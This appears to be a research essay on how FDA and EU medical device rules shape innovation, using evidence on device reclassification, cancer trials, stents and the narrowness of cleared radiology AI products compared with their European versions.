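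Firms that anticipated the regulatory change would produce this pattern. An invention that a firm patents within months of an announcement probably rests on earlier work, and a firm that had petitioned for the change could have started that work in advance. But firms have most reason to petition where they already hold promising inventions, and in that case the inventions led to the change of class. The larger increase therefore does not measure the value of foresight, and the main estimates leave out the petitioned device types.

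Firms with the least experience of FDA review responded most to the cheaper route, increasing their submissions by about 850%, compared with 50% for the most experienced. Approval is evidently harder to get for firms that don't know the process, which should matter for AI start-ups too.

Most radiology AI is already in Class II, so the closest comparison is the move from Class II to Class I, which usually removes the need for a 510(k). The results for this move are less certain. In Rogers's preferred comparison, with device types that had similar records, patent filings rose by about 10 a year from a level of 16, an increase that could be due to chance. In the other two comparisons, the increase was above 30 a year. The 510(k) may discourage some innovation, but the large and consistent effects come from removing the premarket approval requirement, which applies to few AI products.

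In *Comments on "Regulating the Innovators"*, the economist Matthew Fiedler discussed an earlier version of the paper, which had similar results. He accepted that a change of class can have big effects on patenting and entry, especially the move from Class III to Class II. But he called these effects "likely not readily generalizable", because the devices that moved had very different profiles from those that stayed in Class III. Rogers also describes the estimates as applying to lower-risk devices within each class. For the move from Class II to Class I, Fiedler asked why the FDA had put the treated and matched device types in different classes to begin with.

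Fiedler also questioned the evidence on safety. Rogers found that serious incidents fell after device types moved from Class II to Class I, and attributed this to firms' greater exposure to lawsuits once they lost the legal protection of FDA clearance. But the FDA's incident database included manufacturers' reports only from 1996, around when many of these types changed class, so the low counts from earlier years are a poor baseline. After moves from Class III to Class II, Rogers's preferred comparison shows about three more hospitalisations a year per device type, from a starting level of 0.25. Wider use of the devices may explain some of that increase, and the other two comparisons are too imprecise to confirm it.

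Nearly all of this evidence concerns the amount of innovation, not its direction. To study direction, Rogers used a statistical model that groups patents into topics by their shared words. After device types moved from Class III to Class II, patenting grew especially in topics such as catheter delivery systems and polymer coatings. Lighter review seems to have changed which improvements firms worked on. But each device type, such as contact lenses, has a fixed purpose, so the data cannot show whether cheaper approval leads firms to combine more purposes in one product.

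### A pull toward quick proof

The closest parallel to a pull toward easily validated AI comes from cancer drugs. *Do Firms Underinvest in Long-Term Research?* (Budish, Roin and Williams, 2015) tested whether firms favour drugs that they can bring to market quickly. Nobody can observe how long the trials of an undeveloped drug would have taken, but the survival rate of a group of cancer patients predicts how long a trial in that group would take. A cancer drug usually has to help patients live longer to win approval, so a trial can finish soon if most patients die within a year but takes much longer if most survive for ten.

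Two prostate cancer trials published in 2011 illustrate the difference. One, funded by a biotechnology firm, tested a treatment for cancer that had spread. It followed patients for a median of about 13 months and took three years. The other, funded by the US government's National Cancer Institute, concerned cancer still confined to the prostate. It followed patients for about nine years and took 18 years.

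Budish and colleagues divided cancer patients into 201 groups by organ and stage, and counted the trials open to each group between 1973 and 2011. Groups with a five-year survival rate ten percentage points higher had about 9% fewer trials. There were nearly 12,000 trials for cancers that had spread (around 10% survival) and about 6,000 for localised cancers (around 70% survival). Only about 500 trials aimed to prevent cancer. The pattern remained after adjusting for the number of patients or for the years of life they lost.

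Patents may be part of the reason. A drug firm normally files its patent before trials begin, and the patent expires 20 years later however long the trials take. The value of the protected sales that remain, measured in years of profit, is

p × (dᶜ − dᵀ) ÷ (1 − d)

where p is the probability that the drug succeeds, c is the number of years before it reaches the market, T is the length of the patent, and d is what a dollar of profit next year is worth to the firm today. (The value of d also allows for the chance that a better drug comes along.)

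Suppose the annual discount factor d is 0.9 and success is certain. A drug that takes three years to reach the market is worth about 6.1 years of profit, and one that takes 18 years is worth about 0.3, a twentieth as much. Because patients can keep using a drug after its patent expires, the slower drug is still worth about a fifth as much to society as the faster one, discounted at the same rate. Firms will therefore pass over some slow projects that society would want. US law narrows this gap by returning up to five years of patent life to some drugs. The gap would be wider if firms were more impatient than society, and Budish and colleagues could not tell how much patent expiry and impatience each contribute.

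Early cancers might also attract fewer trials because they are scientifically harder to treat. The study tested this explanation using surrogate endpoints, which are early measurements that a regulator accepts in place of survival. For leukaemias and lymphomas, the FDA has accepted blood cell counts and related measures, so a trial can finish quickly even if patients live for years. Among these cancers, groups with higher survival did not have fewer trials.

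The FDA did not choose at random where to accept surrogate endpoints, and blood cancers differ from solid tumours in other ways. But if blood cancers were just easier to study, they would have more trials at every survival rate. That would not by itself explain why longer survival is associated with fewer trials in solid tumours but not in blood cancers.

Publicly funded trials also became scarcer as survival rose, which is reasonable, since society prefers quick results too. The decline was significantly steeper for privately funded trials, although the registry did not record the sponsor of about half the trials. Each of the six drugs the FDA had approved to prevent cancer relied on either a surrogate endpoint or publicly funded trials. Budish and colleagues estimate that US patients diagnosed in 2003 lost about 890,000 years of life because of slow routes to market. They assume that research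 on other cancers would respond to shorter trials as research on blood cancers did.

This result concerns the direction of innovation, because firms chose some feasible drugs over others. It is evidence that firms favour products that can be verified quickly, but not that they favour narrow ones, since a drug that prevents one cancer is as narrow as a drug that treats it. The equivalent choice in AI would be between software that finds a collapsed lung and software that predicts heart attacks over five years.

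Developers can test such software on old patient records instead of waiting for new patients' outcomes, which isn't possible with a new drug. They would still face a long wait if they claimed that the software improves patients' health, because that depends on what doctors do with its output. Losing patent time during review should also matter less to a software firm that relies less on patents, though a model could be outdated before a long review ends if better ones arrive quickly.

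*The European Medical Device Ecosystem* (2026) describes a recent model of the same patent problem for devices in general. EU law can restore some of the patent protection that drug makers lose during approval, but it doesn't do this for device makers. The model estimates that three extra years of protection for Class III devices would raise development effort aimed at Europe by about 13%, though the size of the effect depends on the model's assumptions. According to the review, the claim that delay under the EU's device rules reduces innovation rested largely on firms' self-reports until recently.

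If surrogates can redirect research, a poor one can steer it toward products that don't help patients. Budish and colleagues give the example of prostate-specific antigen, a protein in the blood whose level tends to be higher when prostate cancer is more extensive. The protein does not drive the cancer, so a drug that lowers it may not lengthen anyone's life. Accuracy on stored images is a similar surrogate, since software could find more small tumours without helping patients live longer. A regulator that accepts such evidence shortens the wait but also gives developers a reason to build whatever scores well on stored images.

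### What stricter testing gives buyers

Having fewer products can be worthwhile if doctors learn from testing which ones work. The published 2020 version of Grennan and Town's study of coronary stents measures both the loss of choice and the benefit of testing. Between 2004 and 2013, European doctors had an average of 39 stents to choose from, and US doctors had 11. About 81% of the stents sold in Europe never reached the US, and the rest arrived ten months later than in Europe. Since all of these stents had already been developed, their absence from the US reflects an effect on whether companies sought US approval, not on whether they developed the stents. The number of missing stents also overstates what US patients lost, because those stents made up only 23% of the ones European doctors used.

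In return, US doctors had much better evidence. Firms had published a clinical trial for 85% of FDA-approved stents, but for only 20% of those sold only in Europe. The published trials averaged 1,313 patients for the FDA-approved stents and 280 for the Europe-only stents, and recruiting the extra patients took about nine months.

Grennan and Town estimate that the total benefit to European buyers and makers would fall by 6.4% if the US required no more testing than Europe did, because European doctors also learned from the US trials. In their model, the benefit is greatest when trials last at least 16 months longer than Europe required, and they could not statistically distinguish US policy from that optimum.

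The estimate covers only evidence of effectiveness, since both systems already required evidence of safety. It mainly concerns which stents reach the market and how much doctors know about them, not firms' incentives to invent new ones. If long trials also discourage invention, the best policy would be less strict than the model implies. This could matter a lot, because European buyers' gains over the period came from a growing variety of stents, not from higher average quality among new ones.

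The balance may differ for software, partly because the best trial length in this model increases as trials get cheaper. Testing a program on stored images costs far less than implanting stents in 1,313 people, so a regulator could reasonably ask for a lot of that kind of testing.

Software could also make it easier to learn from ordinary use. Doctors learned little about stents this way, and Grennan and Town note that nobody systematically linked the stents in use to patients' outcomes. They estimate that the total benefit would rise by 15 to 18% if use after approval were as informative as a trial and added no cost. That is an extreme case, but software can record every output, and a hospital could compare those records with later diagnoses. A regulator with such data could demand less testing before sale. Broad products that cover many rare findings would gain the most, although some patients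 would encounter errors that a trial might have caught.

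## What the lists of cleared AI devices show

For AI itself, the largest body of evidence is the FDA's public list of the AI-enabled devices it has authorised. Several research teams have counted the entries and agree that about three-quarters are in radiology and nearly all came through the 510(k) route. One would expect this pattern if developers chose products that are easy to validate and have a predicate, but also if AI had simply worked on medical images first.

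### How the FDA compiles the list

The FDA compiles its list of AI devices mainly by searching the public summaries of its decisions for terms from its AI glossary and by checking each device's classification. It warns that the list is not comprehensive. *Current state of Food and Drug Administration-approved artificial intelligence/machine learning medical devices* (Loganathan, Friedman and colleagues) reviewed 1,016 devices and found no detail about AI in the summaries of 15.6% of them, so a search for AI terms alone would probably miss quite a few products. *Study: Some devices claim AI/ML capabilities in marketing* (Craven, 2023) reports that some firms advertise AI capabilities that do not appear in their 510(k) summaries.

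The agency also adds some devices long after clearing them. In October 2023 the list had 691 entries. According to IntuitionLabs' *FDA-Approved AI Medical Devices List* (2026), a consultancy's guide, the September 2026 version has 807 decisions dated on or before the same day. Subtracting an old total from a new one therefore overstates recent growth.

Each entry is one authorisation, so a product that goes through review five times appears five times. In *Growth, Specialty Distribution, and Regulatory Pathways of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices*, Alshahrani (2026) merged entries with the same maker and product name, which reduced 1,614 entries to 1,195 devices. One company, Aidoc, went from 35 entries to six products, because it had mostly taken its triage software through review repeatedly for different findings. A hospital that buys the whole set may see it as one fairly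 broad product, although the list shows dozens of narrow ones.

Counts of companies vary even more. *Three Decades of Food and Drug Administration Authorizations* (Golshani and Joseph, 2026) reports 740 manufacturers behind the 1,430 authorisations up to December 2025, treating every company name as a separate firm. *Clinical Specialty Expansion of AI-Enabled and Machine Learning–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee and Youn, 2026) reports 576 manufacturers for the same number of authorisations. Consultancies that keep their own tallies also get different totals. The quarterly figures in Innolitics' *Q2 2026 AI/ML FDA Clearances and De Novos* (2026) add up to 167 authorisations for the first half of 2026, while the FDA's list has 181.

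### The latest totals

The September 2026 version covers decisions from September 1995 to June 2026. Alshahrani counts 18 authorisations in 2016 and 335 in 2025, average growth of about 35% a year. Of the 1,614 entries, 1,230 (76.2%) are in radiology, 154 (9.5%) in cardiovascular medicine and 73 (4.5%) in neurology. The 510(k) route accounts for 1,553 (96.2%), and the rest are 40 De Novo grants and 21 premarket approvals.

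"Specialty" here means the FDA panel that led the review, which may not match the specialty of the doctors who use the product. Software that finds strokes on brain scans counts as radiology even if neurologists act on its alerts. Golshani and Joseph found no entries under a psychiatric panel but noted that tools for mental illness may be listed under other panels.

The FDA's list does not give each device's risk class. Rowe, Stubbs and Rowe (2026), in *Mapping the AI-Enabled Medical Device Landscape in Australia and the United States*, added the classes to an extract of 1,357 entries from January 2026, of which 76.5% were in radiology. They put 1,341 entries (98.8%) in Class II, 16 in Class III and none in Class I. Class I devices that need no review cannot appear, because the FDA compiles the list from the records of its reviews. Class III devices need approval, so their scarcity is more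 informative. Developers may be avoiding the expensive approval process, but most of the listed products only advise a doctor, and the FDA might well have put them in Class II regardless of what developers planned.

Rowe and colleagues also sorted the entries by main function. The most common was interpreting images and signals, at 57.5%. Decision support and prediction, which includes triage alerts, made up 28.0%, followed by treatment planning (7.7%), measurement (5.7%) and workflow software (1.1%).

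Alshahrani found that 399 of these 1,614 entries, about a quarter, fall under product codes for imaging equipment such as ultrasound machines and CT scanners, not standalone software. The AI in this equipment typically reduces noise or helps position the patient, and gives no separate diagnosis. Seven large manufacturers hold 72% of the 399. Even if the radiology panel reviewed all 399, removing them would leave radiology with about 68% of the remaining entries, so AI built into imaging equipment explains only a small part of radiology's lead.

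### What the devices do

*How AI is used in FDA-authorized medical devices* (Singh, Bapna and colleagues, 2025) classifies 1,016 authorisations by how they use AI, not only by specialty. *The landscape of artificial intelligence-enabled medical devices* applies the same scheme to intensive care and sets out the scheme's three axes: the clinical function (assessing a patient or guiding an intervention), the type of data, and whether the AI analyses existing data or generates something, such as an improved image.

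AuntMinnie's *New taxonomy clarifies function and data inputs of AI medical devices* describes how the team began with product codes. Some codes determine the classification of every device under them. QFM, for example, always means triage software that works on images. Under other codes, the classification could differ from device to device.

Quantitative image analysis was the most common use, though its share had recently fallen. Singh and colleagues found no evidence of a large language model in any of the devices, which the FDA had authorised by December 2024. Mesko (2026), in *The Current State Of Over 1600 FDA-Approved, AI-Based Medical Devices*, reports that this was still true in September 2026, and that no authorised device used generative AI either. (Much depends on the definition, since some listed scanners use AI to produce images, and at least one recent triage product runs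 on a foundation model.)

The absence of language models from the list is better evidence of regulatory anticipation than the presence of many image analysers. Health care firms sell products based on language models, yet almost four years after the release of ChatGPT none had reached the list. Expected regulation seems to have discouraged developers from filing for clearance. Technical doubts could also explain the absence, because a chatbot that is good enough for paperwork may not be reliable enough for diagnosis.

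None of the three axes measures how many findings a device covers. The scheme also classifies the use the FDA authorised, so a general model cleared to flag one abnormality would look the same as a model that can only flag that abnormality.

### Whether the concentration is easing

Lee and Youn asked whether radiology's dominance is changing. They divided the authorisations into four periods and calculated a concentration index for each period by summing the squares of each specialty's share. The index would be 1 if every device belonged to one specialty.

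| Period | Authorisations | Radiology share | Concentration index |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1995–2015 | 42 | 35.7% | 0.18 |
| 2016–2019 | 190 | 62.1% | 0.43 |
| 2020–2022 | 406 | 85.5% | 0.74 |
| 2023–2025 | 792 | 77.5% | 0.61 |

Radiology's share and the index both fell in the last period by more than chance would explain, but they are nearly the same measure. Radiology's share of 85.5%, when squared, contributes 0.73 to the index for 2020–2022, which is almost all of it.

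Golshani and Joseph looked at the same years one by one and saw no sustained decline in radiology's share. Alshahrani, with six more months of data, found that the share since 2023 (76.8%) was close to the average for all earlier years (75.4%). Radiology's share seems to have been unusually high from 2020 to 2022, and it is too early to call the decline a trend.

Growth outside radiology came mostly from products with well-defined tasks. Neurology had 6 entries in 2020–2022 and 53 from 2023 to mid-2026. By Alshahrani's count, 21 of the 53 were surgical navigation and robotic guidance systems, and 14 analysed sleep or the brain's electrical activity. In anaesthesiology, half of the 22 new entries were home tests for sleep apnoea. AI has spread to more parts of medicine, but there are no obvious signs that individual products are getting broader.

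Radiology's share of authorisations also varies by type of company. Lee and Youn found that it was 93% for large established firms and 72% for start-ups, a gap that did not change significantly over time. All these firms face the same FDA rules, so regulation alone can't explain the gap, although firms that already own radiology predicates may find the rules easier to meet.

### The route that Viz.ai opened

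Viz.ai makes software that looks for a blocked large artery in the brain on CT scans and alerts the stroke team. When the FDA granted the company's De Novo request in February 2018, it created a new regulation and product code, QAS, for triage and notification software.

Hillis and colleagues report that the FDA had cleared 30 more devices under QAS by July 2022. Alshahrani reports 85 by June 2026, from 27 manufacturers. That is about three clearances per manufacturer, which means many of the 85 must be new versions of an existing product or additional findings for it.

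The FDA also created the triage code QFM under the same regulation. The first device to receive it, cmTriage, used Viz.ai's product as its predicate. Firms have since used QFM for chest X-ray software that flags fluid around the lungs. The regulation began with blocked brain arteries, but within a few years it also covered quite different organs and diseases.

QFM's minimum area under the curve of 0.95 can affect which findings a firm files. Suppose a firm's chest X-ray model scores 0.98 for collapsed lungs, 0.96 for fluid and 0.91 for small nodules. If the threshold applies to each finding, the firm can file the first two but must improve the nodule detector or leave it out, even if radiologists would find it useful as it is. The threshold favours abnormalities that are easy to tell from normal anatomy. It doesn't penalise rare diseases as such, because the area under the curve doesn't depend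 on how common a disease is.

The code also limits what the software may show. A triage product reports that an image is suspicious but does not mark the suspicious area. Hillis and colleagues give the example of a chest X-ray product whose European version does provide a heat map. To show the location in the US, a developer needs a different kind of clearance, even if the model already computes the location.

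Fewer 510(k) clearances followed other De Novo grants. The table uses Alshahrani's counts of later clearances under the same code, which include further submissions by the original firm.

| Function | De Novo grant | Later 510(k) clearances |
|---|---|---|
| Alerts for blocked large brain arteries on CT | 2018 | 85 |
| Diagnosis support for breast MRI | 2017 | 21 |
| Polyp detection during colonoscopy | 2021 | 19 |
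| Detection of wrist fractures on X-rays | 2018 | 9 |
| Guidance for taking heart ultrasound images | 2020 | 7 |
| Measurement of vital signs by camera | 2021 | 6 |

If the lack of a predicate had been holding firms back, others should have followed soon after each grant. Of the 19 grants made before 2023, 16 had at least one later clearance by June 2026, which fits that prediction. But QAS alone accounts for 85 of the 181 follow-on clearances, so a cheaper route does not reliably attract many competitors. Demand probably explains much of the difference. Studies in hospitals have found that Viz.ai's software shortens the time to treat or transfer stroke patients, which gave competitors a good reason to copy it.

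Counting by product code also misses some followers. cmTriage relied directly on Viz.ai's device but is not among the 85 because it has a different code.

### How tasks change from one predicate to the next

The 510(k) rule on intended use may keep developers less close to existing tasks than it sounds. In *FDA-cleared artificial intelligence and machine learning-based medical devices*, Muehlematter, Bluethgen and Vokinger (2023) traced the predicates of AI devices cleared between 2019 and 2021. More than a third of the devices descended from a predicate that did not use AI, and the AI's task often changed along the chain of predicates, especially in radiology.

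The FDA evidently reads "same intended use" broadly enough that a device for triaging one condition can serve as the predicate for a device that triages another. This weakens the argument that 510(k) clearance confines developers to the tasks of earlier products. A firm can often find a similar enough predicate for a new narrow function, but one is harder to find for software that writes open-ended reports, which is more than one step away from any single-task predicate.

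Developers can also expand a product after its first clearance. Innolitics counted 84 AI devices that the FDA cleared through 510(k) in the second quarter of 2026. Twelve were cleared through Special 510(k)s, a shorter submission for changes to a firm's own device, and these changes included new outputs and new patient populations. A study that looked only at first clearances would understate the range of the industry's products.

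### Other reasons for radiology's lead

Radiology has had a common digital format for its images, known as DICOM, since the 1980s and 1990s, which made it relatively easy to assemble large labelled collections for training models. Lee and Youn cite this head start as a likely cause, as do Golshani and Joseph, though neither study measured it.

Working with images does not by itself explain why radiology has so many entries, since pathologists and eye doctors also work with images and each of their panels has only ten entries on the list. Pathology departments digitised their slides much later, which supports the explanation based on data. But six of the ten pathology entries needed a De Novo request or premarket approval, compared with 1.5% of the radiology entries, so developers in pathology also faced a harder route.

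Alshahrani found the same pattern across the list. Outside radiology, 11.2% of entries came through De Novo or premarket approval, and the difference from radiology persisted after adjusting for the date. This is probably because radiology has more predicates, starting with a mammography product in 1998. Developers who want to avoid an expensive review therefore have a reason to choose radiology. But predicates also accumulate wherever the technology works first, so cause and effect are hard to separate.

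Radiology's share fell after 2022, even though its growing stock of predicates should have made it more dominant. One possible reason is that De Novo grants were creating predicates in other specialties. Polyp detectors fit this explanation well. The FDA granted the first De Novo request for one in 2021, and they made up 16 of the 22 entries in gastroenterology and urology since 2023. But the data and clinical evidence improved at about the same time, as researchers collected large sets of labelled colonoscopy videos and randomised trials showed that the software helps doctors find more growths.

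Existing suppliers have commercial reasons to stay in radiology. A company that sells scanners can add AI to a machine that hospitals already buy, and its sales staff already know the customers. This would explain the 93% radiology share among large established firms regardless of what the FDA required.

Direct payment for AI devices is a weaker explanation. According to trade reporting cited by IntuitionLabs, Medicare, the US public insurance programme for older people, had set a payment for only about ten AI devices by mid-2024, when the list had some 950 entries. Those payments cannot have drawn hundreds of products into radiology. But hospitals earn money from scans, so they may buy software that lets them scan more patients even if nobody pays for it separately.

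### Radiology also leads in Australia

If US rules caused the concentration in radiology, it should be weaker in countries with different rules. Rowe and colleagues compared the FDA's list with that of Australia's regulator, the Therapeutic Goods Administration, which had 125 entries in January 2026. Radiology made up 60.8% of the Australian entries. Merging repeat entries for the same product hardly changed the gap between the two countries, with radiology at 74.1% in the US and 60.2% in Australia.

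The Australian list had a larger share of software for measurement (20.8%), treatment planning (16.8%) and workflow (8.0%) than the FDA's list. Part of this difference comes from how the regulators compile their lists. Australia includes Class I devices, which manufacturers register by declaring that they comply, and these made up 18.4% of its entries. Similar products in the US may need no review and therefore not appear on the FDA's list.

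Australia is not an independent test either. Its regulator accepts evidence of approval from the FDA and from Europe. Of the 125 entries on its list, 71 match a product on the FDA's list, and the FDA listed 56 of those first. A firm may therefore design a product for US review and then sell it in Australia, so Australia's list may also reflect the influence of US rules.

Based on the published totals, 23 of the remaining 54 entries, which have no FDA match, are in radiology (43%), compared with 75% of the matched entries. This difference is consistent with US rules steering products made for the US market toward radiology. But the numbers are small, and the 54 probably include many low-risk products that could not appear on the FDA's list. The comparison would be more convincing if it covered only products that need review in both countries.

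### Data that would separate the causes

All of these counts cover only cleared devices, so they omit products that firms abandoned, never filed or withdrew during review, as well as those the FDA turned down. Records of unsuccessful and withdrawn submissions would show whether firms seek approval for broad products and fail, or do not seek it at all.

Comparing the FDA's list with research output would help to separate technical limits from regulatory ones. If radiology accounted for three-quarters of the medical AI models that researchers had tested successfully in more than one hospital, its share of the list would need no regulatory explanation. If it accounted for only a third, something between the laboratory and clearance would have to be favouring it, and researchers could look at payment and approval costs in turn.

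To measure narrowness, someone would have to read the intended-use statements and count the findings and tasks in each. The count should track each product across its clearances, so that 35 clearances for six products aren't counted as 35 separate tools. Alshahrani suggests that regulators publish intended use, AI function and type of evidence in a standard format, which would make the count much easier. Devices sold only in Europe would be harder to include because their intended-use statements are not public, as *The landscape of artificial intelligence-enabled medical devices* notes. The FDA has said it will begin to mark devices that contain foundation models, which would at least identify narrow products that contain a general model.

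Researchers could also use the 40 De Novo grants to repeat for AI what Rogers did for reclassified devices. They could pair each newly authorised function with a similar one that still lacked a predicate, and compare the patents, clinical trials and job advertisements for both. As in that study, the timing of early work and submissions would help separate effects on development from effects on filing. The analysis would also have to account for the dates of new Medicare payments and large data releases, since any of these could produce a similar jump.

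## The same AI products under different regulators

The FDA's list shows what firms submitted and the agency accepted, but not what else the software could do. Versions sold in other countries can show some of this, because they usually come from the same engineers, training images and model. If a product detects ten abnormalities in Europe and only two in the United States, the developer must have known how to build the other eight.

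The comparison holds the technology only roughly constant, because firms update their models and the versions on sale in two countries may differ. A detector that meets one regulator's standard may also fail another's, and payment and the risk of lawsuits vary between countries. Still, the comparison makes the rival explanation that the AI did not work much less likely.

### Three chest X-ray products

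Hillis and colleagues compared chest X-ray software from Annalise.ai (Australia), Lunit (South Korea) and Qure.ai (India). In Europe, their products had CE marks for 124, 10 and 15 findings respectively, while the FDA had cleared the same algorithms for 5, 2 and 1. The European versions of Annalise's and Lunit's software could also show where an abnormality was, for example with a heat map, while the US versions gave only a yes or no for each finding.

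The European numbers came from the firms' own websites, and firms can count findings differently. Annalise's five US findings, for instance, count collapsed lung and tension pneumothorax, an especially dangerous kind of collapsed lung, separately. So the exact ratio of 124 to 5 matters less than that all three firms had much longer lists in Europe.

Annalise built the broad product first. It won the CE mark for 124 findings in its first year of business, according to its announcement *Annalise CXR is CE marked for use in the UK and Europe*. Its first US clearance, in February 2022, covered only collapsed lung, as *annalise.ai Announces FDA 510(k) Clearance for Additional CXR Findings* reports. In a later press release, *Annalise.ai builds momentum in U.S. market with seven additional FDA-cleared findings*, the firm described its US findings as a subset of what it already sold elsewhere.

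### How the US versions have changed

The three firms' US products have since diverged.

| Developer | Findings with a CE mark in the 2024 comparison | FDA-cleared findings in the 2024 comparison | US chest X-ray clearances by 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annalise.ai | 124 | 5 | Triage for the same 5 findings |
| Lunit | 10 | 2 | Triage for the same 2 findings |
| Qure.ai | 15 | 1 | Triage for 2 findings, marking of lung nodules, and marking of suspicious areas in 6 broad categories |

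The FDA (2025) record for Annalise's chest X-ray software still lists five findings and no location. An FDA (2026) record from March shows a more recent clearance, but it is for signs of stroke on brain CT scans, so it doesn't change the chest X-ray count.

Annalise's 2025 submission reused test images of 3,252 cases from three earlier submissions. The area under the curve was between 0.972 and 0.989 for every finding, above the 0.95 that the QFM triage code requires.

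Lunit has hardly expanded its US chest X-ray product. *Lunit, Inc*, a page in an independent database of FDA records, lists six clearances up to April 2026. Only one, from November 2021, is for chest X-rays, and the other five are for breast imaging. Lunit therefore knew how to get products through FDA review but put its later efforts into breast imaging. The records don't show whether it did so because of the rules or because it expected more revenue from breast imaging.

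Over the same period, Lunit's European chest X-ray product got broader. DI Europe's *Lunit INSIGHT CXR4 Gains CE-MDR Certification, Expands AI Capabilities for Chest Imaging* reports that the newest version covers 12 abnormalities, including bone fractures. Lunit (2025) says it validated this version for patients aged four or older, whereas its US clearance covers only adults. The European version can also flag an X-ray as normal. The US labels for Annalise's and Qure's triage software exclude using the results to rule out a finding.

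Qure's US count was already out of date when the comparison appeared in March 2024. In August 2023 the FDA had cleared Qure's software for triage of two findings, collapsed lung and fluid around the lungs, with Lunit's US product as the predicate. Another FDA record covers Qure software that, unlike the triage products, shows the doctor where to look, by marking suspected lung nodules between 6 and 30 millimetres across.

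The biggest change came in January 2026, when the FDA cleared Qure's qXR-Detect. According to the FDA (2026), the software marks any suspicious area on a chest X-ray and assigns it to one of six categories: lung, pleura (the lining around the lungs), bone, the central chest including the heart, hardware such as implanted devices, or other. AuntMinnie's *Qure.ai secures FDA clearance for chest x-ray CAD software* reports that Qure now has 26 cleared indications across nine X-ray and CT products.

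These six categories are not comparable with the 15 findings in Qure's European product. A mark labelled "lung" could mean a tumour or pneumonia, and the doctor has to work out which. The US product covers many abnormalities but gives less detail about each. Its output is also fairly easy to verify, because the doctor can look at the marked area.

### Breadth was possible but expensive

Qure's predicate for qXR-Detect was Chest-CAD, an Imagen Technologies product with almost the same categories. Imagen had submitted it in 2021, so a broad predicate for chest X-rays was available well before Qure used it. Annalise and Lunit could have tried the same route, so the lack of a suitable predicate can't fully explain why they stayed with a few triage findings.

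The required evidence is a more likely reason. On its own, qXR-Detect had an area under the curve below 0.95 in four of its six categories, the lowest being 0.879 for bone. Triage software under the QFM code could not pass with those scores. But qXR-Detect is detection software, and Qure also tested whether it helped doctors.

In that test, 18 doctors read 301 X-rays with and without the software, at least 28 days apart. The software, which would have failed as a triage product, raised their combined score for detecting and locating abnormalities from 0.69 to 0.75, where 1 is perfect, and reduced false marks per image from 0.42 to 0.33.

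Studies with doctors cost much more than tests on stored images. *Narrow vs Generative AI*, Dreyer's slides for the FDA, estimates that testing triage software costs hundreds of thousands of dollars and takes several months, while a study with doctors costs millions and takes years. These are rough figures from a radiologist who wants the rules to change, but the difference is large enough to explain why a firm might settle for triage software that doesn't show locations.

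Selling imaging AI for triage is cheaper, but it also changes what the product does for radiologists. Dreyer argues that triage software adds to their workload, since they still have to examine every image and the software doesn't show them what it found. By his count, diagnostic AI in the US covers only 42 of 3,581 possible imaging findings, or about 1%.

### Eye and pathology software

Other specialties appear to have even larger gaps. In *The FDA's AI Double-Talk*, a June 2026 RealClearHealth commentary, Dreyer and Hillis wrote that 97% of AI devices for eye care were available in the EU and 8% in the US, and that the FDA had authorised only one of 26 pathology products available in Europe and Britain. Both also worked on the 2024 chest X-ray comparison. They disclosed ties to Harrison.ai, Annalise's parent company, through board service and research, and defended its petition to the FDA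 for an alternative route.

*A scoping review of artificial intelligence as a medical device* (Ong, Taribagil and colleagues, 2025) found 36 products that interpret images of the eye. Of these, 35 had approval in the EU, eight in Australia and three in the US, but none had approval in all three places.

The review also gives some direct evidence that the US products are narrower. All three detect only diabetic retinopathy, which is damage to the retina caused by diabetes. Twelve of the European products detect several eye diseases, and none of those twelve had US approval. Three products are too few to be conclusive, since a random draw of three from the 36 would miss all twelve broader products 28% of the time. But the US products are connected, because the first came through the De Novo route and the other two used it as their predicate.

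All three US products had forward-looking trials at several sites, while several European approvals relied on existing records. Ong and colleagues suggest that both regulation and payment contributed to the gap. Since the FDA's Breakthrough Devices Program has done little to close it, they suggest that market factors may matter more. But the program offers faster review and more contact with the agency while still requiring the underlying evidence, so its limited effect doesn't show that market factors matter more.

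The pathology figure is weaker because *Public evidence on AI products for digital pathology* (Matthews, McGenity and colleagues, 2024) included only products with a European or British mark, which excluded any product sold only in the US. The review shows that few of the included products had reached the US by late 2023, but not how many pathology products each market had.

Radiology had a smaller gap in the number of products. In *Artificial intelligence in radiology*, van Leeuwen, Schalekamp and colleagues (2021) found that 51 of the 100 CE-marked products they examined also had FDA clearance. That count includes a product even if its US version does much less, so it would miss the differences in the chest X-ray products.

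### Many products reached the US before Australia

Of the 71 entries that Rowe and colleagues found on both the US and Australian lists, 56 joined the US list first. This suggests that FDA review does not generally keep products out, because if it did, firms would tend to launch elsewhere first.

This is good evidence against the idea that the US always gets AI products last. But Australia accepts FDA approval as evidence, which gives firms a reason to apply in the US first. US manufacturers also account for 29% of all Australian entries, and they would naturally start at home. The dates are when products joined each list, which may not be when doctors could first use them.

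Rowe and colleagues matched products regardless of version. Software that covers 124 findings in Australia and five in the US would count as a single match. The study therefore shows where products arrived first, but not where they could do more. A firm may well enter the US early with a narrow version and sell a broader one elsewhere. The 71 matches also exclude any product that never reached the US.

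### The evidence behind European products

A longer list of findings helps patients only if the software detects them reliably. Of the 100 European radiology products in the 2021 review, 64 had no peer-reviewed evidence that they worked, and only 18 had studies of whether they changed diagnoses, treatment, patients' health or costs.

The other reviews found similar weaknesses. Seven of the 36 eye products had no published evidence of performance. Only 11 of the 26 pathology products had peer-reviewed results on images from an institution that had not supplied the training data. Firms without publications may still have tested their products and shown the data privately to a notified body.

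But many products had not needed a notified body, because the previous EU rules let firms certify low-risk devices themselves. Of the 26 pathology products, 24 had entered the market this way. At least 32 of the 100 radiology products were also in the lowest risk class. Van Leeuwen and colleagues found that similar products, including some for chest X-rays, were in different risk classes. Part of Europe's apparent openness to broad AI may therefore have come from lenient rules that the EU has since tightened.

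Some European claims were also vague. *How AI should be used in radiology* (van Leeuwen, Hedderich and colleagues, 2024) checked the intended-use statements of 139 products for six basic items, such as the medical condition, the patients and the user. Only seven statements included all six, and 29 specified the patients. Thirteen contained disclaimers that contradicted the product's claims. One chest X-ray tool, for example, listed suspected findings and showed their locations but was "not intended to be used as a diagnostic device".

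Annalise's US label is much more specific. It limits the software to patients aged 22 or older, warns that scarring can cause more false alarms for fluid around the lungs, and notes that the firm tested spinal fracture detection only on X-rays of upright patients. The public record gives the accuracy for each of the five findings. European rules do not require a comparable public summary, so a hospital may struggle to find out how well the software detects the rarest of the 124 findings.

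Still, weak European rules can't explain the whole gap. Annalise's chest X-ray software later received a certificate under the stricter current regulation, in class IIb, according to *Annalise Enterprise CXR granted CE Mark under MDR class IIb*. Lunit also has a certificate under that regulation for its 12 findings. A notified body accepted these broader products, but the public cannot see all the data it relied on.

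### Whether US rules also affect development

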